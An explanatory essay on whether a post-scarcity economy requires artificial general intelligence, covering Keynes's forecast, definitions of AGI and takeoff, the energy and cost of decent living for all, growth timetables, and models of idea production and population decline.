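# Does a post-scarcity economy require artificial general intelligence, and would a slow takeoff still deliver one?

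## What post-scarcity, general AI and takeoff mean

A post-scarcity economy is a hypothetical economy in which most goods and services are available to everyone at little or no cost, and people do little of the work of producing them. Karl Marx sketched something like it in the nineteenth century, and science fiction has often returned to it, usually with machines doing the work. Much of the present interest comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. AGI might bring abundance, but it is unclear whether abundance requires it, since ordinary growth and more limited machines have already made many goods cheap. It is also unclear how much the speed of takeoff matters. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI that transforms the economy, and it might last days or decades. A slower takeoff would delay abundance,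 which could affect whether people alive now live to see it.

### Scarcity and its absence

Economists call a good scarce when having more of it means giving up something else. A free good is one that society can have in any quantity without giving anything up, and the traditional examples are air and seawater. Ideas come close, since any number of people can copy one at almost no cost, though patents and copyrights deliberately make ideas scarce again so that people can profit from creating them. A good can have a price of zero and still be scarce. A patient in a public hospital may pay nothing for an operation, but the surgeon could have spent that time treating someone else.

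Some goods would stay scarce in any economy, including positional goods, whose value depends on having more or better than other people. Post-scarcity therefore does not require every good to become a free good. The term needs a threshold for how much scarcity can remain, and writers set it at very different levels.

The lowest standard is the needs standard, under which everyone has enough food, housing, health care, schooling and energy for a decent life. A society can meet it by sharing out scarce goods, even while nearly all adults work full time. Under the affluence standard, everyone can consume what an average household in a rich country consumes today. The level is fixed at today's because a target tied to the incomes of the rich could rise as fast as anyone approached it. Under the near-free standard, the strongest, most goods and services cost almost nothing and take hardly any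 human labour to produce.

These standards differ enough that two people can agree on every fact about the economy and still disagree about whether post-scarcity needs AGI, because one is using the first standard and the other the third.

### Keynes's forecast

John Maynard Keynes was the first economist to state the idea clearly, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He was writing during a slump, and thought the gloom had hidden the longer trend. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930. The "economic problem", his term for the struggle for subsistence, would then be solved or at least within sight of solution, provided there were no important wars or increase in population.

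Keynes reasoned from compound growth, in which each year's increase is a percentage of a total that includes earlier increases. After t years of growth at a rate g, an economy is (1 + g)^t times its starting size, so it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years and grows tenfold in about 116. Keynes's range corresponds to growth of between 1.4% and 2.1% a year for a century. He assumed only that rates he could already observe would continue. He supposed that capital might grow by 2% a year and thought that technical efficiency was improving by more than 1%.

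Growth alone would not solve the economic problem if people always wanted more, so Keynes distinguished two kinds of need. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, but they feel relative needs only because satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, but claimed that at some point, perhaps soon, people would have satisfied their absolute needs well enough to prefer spending their remaining energy on something other than economic gain.

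In the essay, Keynes proposed a fifteen-hour week of three-hour shifts to spread the remaining work as widely as possible, because he thought people bred to labour would be miserable without any. He did not calculate that production would require fifteen hours from each worker. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* gives the more common version, in which people would need to work fifteen hours a week for subsistence and comfort.

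Output per person in Britain and the United States is already within the range he forecast, a few years before the deadline, even though a world war began nine years after he wrote and the world's population has roughly quadrupled. His forecast about leisure has done badly, since a full-time job in a rich country still takes well over thirty hours a week. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* also judges it far off.

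Explanations differ for why working hours did not keep falling as incomes rose. *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames distribution, because hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. Keynes had supposed that "we are all of us, on the average" eight times better off, which conflates the average with everyone. An average can rise eightfold while many people gain much less. Keynes's own concept of relative needs offers another explanation, since people who want to keep up with their neighbours will go on working however rich they all become. Either way, the record shows that an economy can reach the level of output at which Keynes expected abundance without its members feeling or acting as though they had it.

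### General AI and full automation

Keynes expected ordinary machinery to end scarcity. He thought that within his own lifetime farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took. Such machines are specialised. Their counterpart in computing is narrow AI, which does particular tasks well, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins, but cannot replace people in all kinds of work.

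The border between narrow and general AI has become harder to draw because current systems handle many kinds of task, though unevenly. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which describes a benchmark made of remote-work projects, notes that people have general cognitive skills that a calculator lacks. An AI system that could automate all of today's remote work would probably have many of those skills too, and so be able to take on new jobs as they arose. The paper cautions that a system could complete every project in the benchmark and still do worse than people at work the benchmark leaves out, such as tutoring or managing a team.

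Researchers' definitions of AGI differ mainly in whether they are based on economic effect or mental ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI economically, as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. This is close to the definition in the founding charter of the AI company OpenAI. The report also describes alternatives, including a psychological scheme that compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57% on it.

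*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the standard objection to economic definitions of general AI, which is that economic value is not a cognitive property. Whether a machine can replace a clerk depends partly on the clerk's wage, which has nothing to do with the machine's intelligence. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure cognitive ability, but it has less force when the question is how much an economy can produce. According to the same paper, a market-based definition may still suit a forecast about labour.

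Full automation is the state in which machines can do every task in production, cognitive and physical, for no more than a person would cost. AGI as defined here covers only the cognitive tasks. An AI system might diagnose a burst pipe from a photograph, but a person or robot would still have to close the valve to stop the flooding.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) builds this point into a model of production:

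Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Here Y is output, H is human cognitive work, and K is physical capital, which includes ordinary machines, robots and the computers on which AI runs. The inner function G combines human and artificial thinking into cognitive input, and the outer function F combines that input with the machines that act on the physical world. In the model, the two inputs to F are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. In the extreme case, output equals whichever of the two is smaller. If an economy starts with 100 units of each and AI raises cognitive input to a million, output stays at 100 until somebody builds more machines. With milder complementarity, output would rise, but by far less than cognitive input.

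In the model, AI can progress through three stages within G. At first, people use it as a tool. Later, it performs some essential tasks alone while others still need a person. Finally, it can substitute for people in all essential tasks. Even then, output depends on the stock of physical capital.

Cost is another reason AGI is not the same as full automation. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) distinguishes the share of tasks AGI could in principle perform from the share firms actually hand over to it after weighing costs, profits and the difficulty of changing. Firms have a reason to automate faster once a machine costs no more than the wage. Until then, they may leave a capable machine unused because a person is cheaper.

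AI researchers seem to expect full automation of labour to come long after machines can outperform people at every task. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median estimate was 2047 for such machines and 2116 for full automation. Both estimates are too old, by the standards of the field, to rely on. The 69-year gap is also puzzling, because a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how the questions were framed and part to the second milestone's requirement that machines be deployed as well as invented.

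### Two meanings of takeoff

Definitions of "takeoff" also differ in whether they describe what machines can do or what the economy does with them. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff by capability, as the period from when a system reaches roughly human level until its intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of competing definitions, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord set the boundaries differently, calling a takeoff of some months fast and one of some years slow.

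Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed an economic definition of slow takeoff in a 2018 blog post. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, whereas the world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest sustained growth in history. The definition also allows for no takeoff at all, if AI arrives but growth never reaches a very high rate. The catalogue suggests 30% a year as the threshold.

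Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, generalised the rule to look for precedents. He asked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times that number. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. Estimates for these periods are very rough. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception, so it counts as slow by this test.

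The term "slow takeoff" often misleads people. In Christiano's sense, it means a transition that gives economic warning, which can still be short. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that "slow" really means "smooth", and tentatively expects smooth takeoffs to take less calendar time on average. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes such a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Many people would have called that a slow takeoff.

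*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* disputes the use of GDP to measure takeoff. An AI system could surpass its makers in a laboratory well before it affected GDP. That is a serious defect in Christiano's definition for someone worried about losing control of AI, but it is closer to a merit for the study of abundance, because an AI capability provides no food or housing until it is used to produce them.

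### Three answers

Some people hold that abundance does not require AGI. Keynes belongs in this group, since nothing in his essay depends on a machine that thinks. The case is strongest for the needs standard, because the world may already have the technology to meet it and lack only the will or the institutions to use that technology. For the affluence standard, the case depends on how long ordinary growth can continue and how long people are prepared to wait.

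Others hold that AGI is necessary, usually with something near the third standard in mind. For production to need hardly any human labour, machines must take over nursing, teaching, repair and management as well as the factory work that specialised machines do well. The main question is whether narrow systems could do all of this, or whether the remaining tasks would keep people at work and prices up.

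A third group replies that even AGI would not be enough. It would need robots to build or clean anything, and the robots would need energy, raw materials and land. Somebody would also own the output, and if the owners kept all of it, a fully automated economy would fail even the needs standard, however much it produced.

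## Meeting everyone's needs with existing technology

If the needs standard does not require AGI, researchers should be able to list what a decent life takes and show that the world could supply it to everyone with existing machines. They have done this mostly for energy. Nearly every good takes energy to make or run, so they can add up houses, meals and bus journeys in a single unit.

### Energy for a decent life

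*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) starts from an inventory of material needs by Rao and Min. To qualify, an item had to satisfy at least one basic need without stopping other people from meeting theirs. It also had to be either the only way to satisfy that need or the way most people in the world strongly preferred.

The resulting standard of living is modest but modern. Each person has 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories of food and 50 litres of water a day, 4 kilograms of new clothing a year and 15 square metres of floor space in a four-person home. Everyone over ten has a phone, and each household has a cooker, a fridge-freezer and one laptop. People travel between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres a year, depending on how densely populated their country is, and have access to schools and hospitals.

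For each item, the researchers multiplied the amount a person uses by the energy it takes to provide one unit. In simplified form, the energy per person is

E = Σ aᵢ × (dᵢ + mᵢ)

where aᵢ is the yearly amount of item i, dᵢ is the energy it takes to run one unit, and mᵢ is the energy it takes to make one, spread over the years it lasts. Clothing takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram to make, so four kilograms add 0.4 gigajoules (GJ) a year. Food takes about 3 kilojoules per kilocalorie, which comes to roughly 2.3 GJ a year.

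The total ranges from 13 to 18.4 GJ per person across 119 countries, mainly because of differences in climate and travel. The average is 15.3 GJ, or about 4,250 kilowatt-hours. That comes to 149 exajoules (EJ, a billion gigajoules each) for the whole world in 2050, over 60% less than the world was using when the study came out. These figures are for final energy, the electricity and fuel that reach users after losses in power stations and refineries.

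This is not strictly a test of existing technology, because Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assume that advanced new buildings replace the entire housing stock and base their cars on what engineers think is achievable in the long term. In their less ambitious scenarios, the average rises to about 24 GJ with smaller households, more floor space, more meat and more flying, to 26 GJ with less advanced technology, and to about 40 GJ with both changes. At 40 GJ, meeting everyone's needs would take just under 400 EJ, only slightly less than the world uses now.

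*How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?* (Hickel and Sullivan, 2024) compares an updated version of these estimates with the world's present resource use. The update gives 14.7 GJ per person a year with the most efficient technology available and 21.5 GJ with good technology already in wide use. The second figure is a better test of whether the world needs new technology. For a population of 8.5 billion, these figures imply 125 to 183 EJ a year, or 30% to 44% of the 418 EJ the world used in 2019. Hickel and Sullivan use the same approach to estimate that decent living would take 28 to 40 billion tonnes of materials a year, or 29% to 42% of present use.

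Their population figure is somewhat low. The 2020 study's totals imply about 9.7 billion people in 2050, who would need half of present energy use at 21.5 GJ each. Such totals also tend to be too low because, as Millward-Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge, researchers listing essential goods are more likely to forget one than to count it twice.

*The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (McElroy and O'Neill, 2024) gives much higher figures. It uses input–output analysis, which traces the labour and resources behind each purchase through the industries that supply it. Its more frugal scenario uses 35 GJ per person and still does not meet essential needs. A "good life" scenario that does meet them uses 73 GJ and 13.2 tonnes of materials per person. According to Leadership for the Ecozoic, an academic partnership, the "good life" scenario would raise energy use 28% above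 its present level.

The disagreement is presumably partly over what belongs on the list of basic needs and partly over how efficiently the economy supplies it. McElroy and O'Neill conclude that limiting consumption to basic needs would not be enough for sustainability unless the systems that provide goods also changed substantially. The claim that existing technology is sufficient therefore depends on using the better technology nearly everywhere. That would be an enormous building programme, but it would not require AGI.

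### The cost of ending extreme poverty

The best evidence on what meeting needs would cost in money, rather than energy, concerns a much lower standard, ending extreme poverty. Extreme poverty is traditionally defined as living on less than $2.15 a day at 2017 prices, adjusted for what money buys in each country. The simplest estimate of the cost is the poverty gap, the sum that would bring every poor person exactly up to that line, which was 0.08% of world GDP in 2023. But nobody could pay it out that precisely, because governments do not know what each household consumes. The surveys that measure consumption typically cover between one person in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

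Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, estimate how much this lack of information adds to the cost. They used household surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people. They trained an algorithm on part of each survey to set payments based on characteristics that officials could check, such as housing materials, then tested the payments on households left out of the training. Reducing extreme poverty from 13% to 1% across these countries would cost $211 billion a year, about four times the cost with perfect information.

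Extrapolated to the world, the cost is $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world GDP. Sahoo and colleagues (2025) used 23 countries in the previous year's version and estimated roughly 0.3%, so the larger sample hardly changed the result. The world spends about eight times as much on alcoholic drinks.

The method uses neural networks, but only as narrow AI, and a government could do without them by setting payments by region alone. This would raise the cost by 45%, but the total would still be well below 1% of world output.

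Several assumptions lower the figure. It is for reducing the poverty rate to 1% rather than zero, because finding the last poor households would mean paying almost everybody. It also excludes the cost of running the scheme, which is probably small, and is based on adding the money to existing programmes. The payments would have to continue every year unless people's other income rose. On average, they would amount to 16% of GDP in the countries studied, so most of those countries would need money from abroad. Inflows that large could push up exchange rates.

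A more basic limitation is that $2.15 a day is far below the needs standard. Using the World Bank's newer line of $3.00 a day, at 2021 prices, raises the cost by 64%, and even that buys very little of the list above. Kharas, Faye and colleagues (2026), in *End of extreme poverty*, put the number of people in extreme poverty at about 800 million in 2025, while Hickel and Sullivan estimate that at least 6.4 billion people, more than 80% of the world's population, lack at least one element of decent living. The cash estimate therefore shows that ending the worst poverty would be cheap, but not that providing decent living for everyone would be.

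### Distribution and political choice

Long before these estimates existed, the American anarchist Murray Bookchin argued in *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971) that technology had already made abundance possible, but that production served profit at the expense of human needs and the natural world. He thought a society no longer had to spend generations accumulating capital before its members could be free. In his view, that removed the excuse for the state and for social hierarchy, and communities could govern themselves and use the technology for their own ends.

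Post-growth economists also think the obstacle is how societies organise production, though they are not generally anarchists. They reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. Economic activity is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs, and growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway. O'Neill and colleagues want an economy whose goal is "enough for all within planetary boundaries", and they fear that explosive AI-driven growth would be catastrophic for the environment.

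Hickel and Sullivan argue on similar grounds for public services, price controls and less production of goods such as private jets. They cite evidence from China, where they measure extreme poverty by comparing incomes with the local cost of food, fuel, clothing and shelter. On that measure, extreme poverty averaged 5.6% between 1981 and 1990, when the state still kept necessities cheap, and rose to a peak of 68% during the market reforms of the 1990s. By the World Bank's measure, however, it fell from 88% in 1981 to zero in 2018.

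If this is right, people can lose access to necessities while their measured incomes rise. The exact percentages are unreliable because they depend on pricing a subsistence basket in an economy where the state set many prices, and goods with low official prices may have been out of stock. The general point about prices is still sound, and it explains why a given income can meet a person's needs in one country but not in another.

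According to Kharas and colleagues, rapid growth in poor countries drove the fall in poverty between 1960 and 2010, through more jobs, better wages and more productive farms. By 2015, 1.1 billion fewer people were in extreme poverty than in 1990. This history weakens the idea that distribution is all that is missing. Progress has since stalled, because poverty is now concentrated in a few fragile states with poor prospects for growth, so the case for redistribution is stronger today than it was in 1990. Hickel and Sullivan also want total output to rise in poor countries, so they disagree with advocates of growth mostly about rich countries and about what to produce.

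In a 2026 survey that Sahoo and colleagues report, 73.5% of respondents in nine rich countries supported giving 0.5% of GDP to governments in poor countries. That would more than pay for the cash transfers. Yet foreign aid from rich countries was only 0.21% of world GDP in 2023, much of it for other purposes, and has since fallen sharply. AI-driven output could make such transfers easier to afford, but someone would still have to decide to make them.

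### Delivery, labour and consumption in rich countries

The energy totals assume that everyone receives exactly the minimum. Hickel and Sullivan add 40%, which is meant to allow for as much inequality as the public considers fair. With the most efficient technology, this brings the total to 175 EJ. Adding the same 40% to their figure for widely used technology gives about 256 EJ, or 61% of present use.

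Making sure everyone gets enough is harder than having enough in total. In 2011, about 100 of the 119 countries in the 2020 study already used more energy than their minimum, but that does not mean all their residents were living decently. In Britain, 4.7 million people lack secure access to nutritious food.

Cash transfers address part of this problem. Kharas and colleagues cite a review of 72 cash programmes that found no evidence, on average, that the money discouraged work. They also cite transfers in Kenya worth about 15% of local GDP that produced very little inflation. But these programmes were mostly small, and nobody has tested the approach at national scale in the way they propose. They concede that cash does not build roads, staff clinics or train teachers. Some leading advocates of cash transfers also have a stake in them. Faye is chief executive of GiveDirectly, a charity that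 makes such transfers, and Stanford Graduate School of Business identifies Paul Niehaus, a co-author of the cost estimate, as another of its founders.

Staffing is a serious gap in the energy studies as well. Rao and Min define the requirements for health care and education partly by the number of physicians and teachers per thousand people. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues convert these requirements into hospital and school floor space, and then into energy. This makes sense for their purpose, but a hospital with no nurses would still meet the requirement.

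McElroy and O'Neill do count labour, and estimate that their standard of a good life would take a 46-hour working week, assuming people work for 80% of the years between 15 and 64. Britain's present consumption takes 65 hours of labour per worker per week, much of it done in other countries. So the standard looks attainable if people work about as much as they do now, provided the world can train enough doctors and teachers and get them to where people need them.

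Critics also object that people in rich countries would have to consume much less. In the 2020 scenario, the countries that use the most energy per person cut their use by about 95%, but this is because the researchers were looking for the lowest possible total. If nobody cut back and all 6.4 billion deprived people each received a full 21.5 GJ on top of what they use today, world energy use would rise by about a third, before any population growth. The real increase would be smaller because most of these people already have part of what they need.

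Energy use would have to fall sharply if the energy also had to be clean. Non-fossil sources supplied nearly 70 EJ when Millward-Hopkins and colleagues wrote, and they cite a projection of about 130 EJ by 2050. That is close to the 149 EJ minimum but far too little to cover rich countries' present consumption as well. Narasimha Rao, a co-author of the study, told his research institute, IIASA (2020), that the worldwide pursuit of unlimited affluence stands in the way of a stable climate, but ending poverty does not. One could accept that existing technology can meet everyone's needs and still doubt that it can do so within strict climate limits while the rich live as they do.

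### A decent minimum and abundance

Few people in rich countries would call a quarter of a laptop and 15 square metres of floor space per person abundance. Hickel and Sullivan describe decent living as a minimum, and think the world's spare capacity could support about three times as much for everyone. That might be comfortable, but it would fall short of the affluence standard. They cite a calculation by Malerba and Oswald that world output would have to grow at least fourfold to raise every poorer country to the level of Denmark, where household income averages $55 per person a day.

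If 8.5 billion people used energy and materials at the average rate of today's advanced economies, the world would also need 1,305 EJ of energy and 240 billion tonnes of materials a year, about 3.1 and 2.5 times what it uses now. More efficient technology could reduce both figures, but redistributing present output could not close the gap.

The near-free standard is further away still, because redistribution does nothing to reduce the labour that production takes.

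## How far growth can go without general AI

Redistribution cannot raise everyone to the affluence standard, so most of the extra output would have to come from growth. Rich countries reached their present incomes without AGI, by growing at ordinary rates for about two centuries. Whether other countries could do the same depends on how long it would take and whether growth can last.

### Timetables at ordinary rates of growth

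Economists compare incomes across countries in international dollars, each of which buys as much as one US dollar buys in the United States. Statistics Times' *Gross World Product per capita* (2025) uses data from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to put world output per person at about $25,955 in 2025. Incomes average below $1,000 a year in the poorest countries and more than 50 times as much in rich ones, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2026).

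A GDP per person of $60,000 is a reasonable round target for the affluence standard, though it includes investment and government spending, so it only roughly measures what households consume. The compound growth that Keynes relied on would reach that target on these timetables.

| Starting point | Multiple needed | Years at 1% | Years at 2% | Years at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World average, about $26,000 | 2.3 | 84 | 42 | 28 |
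| Raising every poorer country to Denmark's level | 4 | 139 | 70 | 47 |
| A country at $5,000 | 12 | 250 | 125 | 84 |
| A country at $1,000 | 60 | 411 | 207 | 139 |

The exact target matters less than the growth rate. With a target of $75,000, the world average would have to rise to 2.9 times its current level, which would take about 11 years longer at 2% annual growth.

The 42-year figure is too optimistic, because the world average could reach $60,000 while billions of people stayed poor. Malerba and Oswald estimate a fourfold rise, which would take until the late 2090s at 2% a year. Even that date assumes that the growth happens where people need it and that the population stays constant.

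In practice, the poorest countries would determine the date. In its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the IMF projects that output per person in sub-Saharan Africa will grow by about 2% a year. At that rate, a country that starts at $5,000 per person would reach $60,000 in the 2150s. Some countries grow much faster. In its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the IMF forecasts that total output in emerging Asia will grow by 4.9% this year. If output per person grew by 4% a year, the same twelvefold rise would take 63 years.

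Poor countries can grow faster than rich ones because they can adopt machines, crops and medicines that already exist, while rich countries have to wait for better ones to be invented. In the seven largest advanced economies, output per person grew by only 0.7% a year between 2008 and 2017, and the IMF puts the average for 2018 to 2027 at 1.3%.

The affluence standard is fixed at a level that rich countries already reach with today's knowledge, so the world could in principle reach it with few new ideas. The near-free standard is far beyond anything a rich country has achieved, and reaching it would require new ideas over a long period.

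### Why lasting growth needs more researchers

Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas. A larger population can add to that stock faster.

Economists describe the process with an idea production function:

new ideas per year = α × S^λ × A^φ

S is research effort, A is the existing stock of knowledge, and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, for example by working on the same problem. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. Earlier discoveries can make later ones easier, as the microscope did for biology, which pushes φ up. But people also tend to make the easiest discoveries first, which pushes it down.

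Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

g = α × S^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ equals 1, the denominator drops out, and a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing at the same rate for ever. If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as knowledge accumulates, so the same number of researchers produce slower and slower growth. The rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, that means λn = (1 − φ)g, or

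g = λn / (1 − φ)

In the long run, then, growth in knowledge is proportional to growth in the number of researchers. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) uses estimates of about 1 for λ and 3 for 1 − φ. With those values, the number of researchers has to grow by 3% a year to sustain 1% annual growth in knowledge.

If the number of researchers instead stopped growing today, with income initially rising by 1% a year, income would keep growing but at a slowing rate. It would take 233 years to double, compared with 70 at a constant 1%, and 2,100 years to quadruple.

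A country can increase its number of researchers faster than its population by moving a larger share of people into research, but that share cannot rise forever. This is why some economists think past growth rates are a poor guide to the future. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a commentary on Jones's work, highlights a rough estimate that temporary sources of this kind supplied about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in the United States since the 1950s. At the remaining 0.3% a year, income would take more than two centuries to double.

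### Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests whether φ is below 1 by measuring research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If a fixed number of researchers could sustain constant growth, this ratio would stay the same. Instead, it fell in every case the paper examines. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

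In an earlier version of their work, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated research productivity for the whole American economy. They measured the output of research as growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. They measured the input by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the rise in effort, since growth in total factor productivity slowed by less than half.

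Bloom and colleagues also measured research productivity for individual technologies, because economy-wide figures could hide steady productivity in each line of research. If the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, each product might get as much attention and improve as fast as before. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and by a similar amount for treatments that reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms in their sample, although the data on firms are less reliable.

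Another objection is that Bloom and colleagues count ideas by proportional improvements, so a new idea has to raise productivity by the same percentage as an old one to count equally. They acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been a more accurate title. Researchers could be as inventive as ever while each invention added a smaller percentage to a larger total. But this makes little difference to the timetables above, because slower percentage growth means a later date whatever the reason.

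The speed of the decline is harder to interpret. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in chip research may have fallen so quickly because so many people worked on it and used up the easier improvements sooner. If so, productivity need not fall as fast in a field that expands slowly. Still, the evidence against φ = 1 is strong, and it implies that growth depends on adding researchers or making each one more productive.

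### What a shrinking population would do

Keeping the number of researchers growing may be difficult because people in most rich countries are having too few children to replace themselves. A stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman. In the United Nations figures from 2019 that Jones uses, the rate was 1.7 in high-income countries as a whole and in China, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. India has since fallen below replacement too, according to the essay *“Actually, the problem in the world is that there are too many rich people.”*

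Jones works out what would happen to growth if the world's population shrank indefinitely. In the simplest version, everyone has some chance of producing ideas, so fewer people means fewer new ideas each year. The number of new ideas falls so quickly that all future ideas add up to a finite amount, much as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. Income per person therefore rises towards a ceiling while the population shrinks towards zero. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet".

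If the population shrinks at a rate η and income now grows at a rate g₀, the ceiling as a multiple of today's income is

(1 + g₀ / γη)^(γ/λ)

where γ = λ / (1 − φ). With income growing by 1% a year, the population falling by 1% a year, and the values of λ and φ given earlier, this is 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Another plausible pair of values gives about 1.9. Income would therefore end up only 60% to 90% above today's level. Even with φ = 1, the most favourable case Jones considers, it would end up 170% higher. Meanwhile, a population of 8 billion would fall to about 3 billion after a century and 400 million after three.

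A ceiling 60% to 90% above the world's average income would be roughly $41,000 to $50,000, which is below the affluence standard. Average income could rise past that, because the ceiling comes from running out of new ideas, and poor countries could still adopt existing ones. Stagnation is a much bigger obstacle to the near-free standard, because a rich country with nearly twice its present income would still need people to do most of its work.

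Jones also considers what happens when people choose how many children to have. Parents do not consider how their children's ideas will benefit strangers, so they may have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this with subsidies, but it might act too late. Once the population is small relative to the stock of knowledge, each extra person adds so little to growth that even the best policy leads to a shrinking population. In his calibration, this point comes when productivity growth has slowed to about 0.1% a year.

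Jones presents this as a possibility and says it is not a forecast. Several forces could prevent it:

- **More capital per person.** If people disappeared but their machines did not, each survivor would have more to work with. Jones replies that machines wear out at 3% to 5% a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1%, so the surplus would never build up. Land lasts longer, but one person with the whole planet to farm would not be rich.
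- **A recovery in births.** Groups that have large families become a larger share of the population over time. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. This would help only if enough of the children went on to have large families themselves.
- **Untapped talent.** Many people who could have become inventors never had the chance, especially in China and India and among women. Training them would raise growth for decades. It would not remove the limit, however. With the same values of λ and φ, it takes eight times as many researchers to double income in the long run.
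- **Longer lives and better machines.** A large fall in mortality would keep the population up, and AI could replace some of the missing researchers.

Of these, AI could make the most difference within a few decades, because people can copy software far faster than they can raise and educate children. But AI does not have to be general to help.

### Cheap energy and conventional automation

*Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes how existing kinds of technology could improve life without AGI. It lists abundant energy first and argues that fewer and fewer technical barriers to it remain, although regulation may still hold back nuclear power and construction.

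Solar power is the best evidence for this optimism. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost nine-tenths, which is about how much it fell during the 2010s. This decline didn't require AGI. Manufacturers improved their methods as they built more panels, and buyers wanted more as prices fell.

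There is enough sunlight to supply everyone with as much energy as people in rich countries use today. Hickel and Sullivan calculate that giving 8.5 billion people the average energy use of today's advanced economies would take 1,305 EJ a year, or an average of 41 trillion watts. Solar farms that average 10 watts per square metre would need about 4 million square kilometres to supply this, which is somewhat larger than India and just under 3% of the world's land. Batteries and power lines would add a great deal to the cost, but electric cars and heat pumps would reduce the energy people need.

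Cheap energy alone would not make everything cheap. If energy makes up 8% of an economy's costs, free energy would make the same goods about 8% cheaper, because people would still pay for the labour, land and machines. The gains could be larger for things that expensive power now rules out, such as desalinating water for ordinary crops. Cheap energy would also remove one of the main environmental objections to everyone living as people in rich countries do.

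The other main hope in the essay is automation that combines robots and software with existing AI. Self-driving vehicles are one example, and the essay predicts more gradual progress in restaurants, factories, cleaning and maintenance. These gains could be large, but not all of them should be added to the growth rates in the table. Economies that grew by 2% a year in the past did so by adopting tractors, electric motors and computers. Cheap solar power and better robots may be needed just to keep growing at 2%.

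A commenter on the essay thinks most of the hopes it describes seem remote without AGI, partly because new ideas will become scarce as populations fall and societies turn to serving the old. Another commenter puts some hope in better education, global health programmes and policies that encourage births. The essay claims only that people could work towards a good future without AGI, not that one is likely.

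### Specialised AI as a substitute for researchers

Narrow AI can ease the shortage of ideas by making each researcher more productive. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Finding one structure in the laboratory can take months or years. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists can now look up a likely structure and move on to the next question, such as which molecule might bind to it.

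A tool like this raises α in the idea production function. One tool gives a single boost, after which ideas keep getting harder to find, so sustaining growth takes a succession of tools. When 1 − φ is 3, α has to rise by 3% a year for a fixed number of researchers to keep income growing by 1% a year, which means doubling about every 23 years. If the number of researchers were falling by 1% a year, α would have to double about every 17 years.

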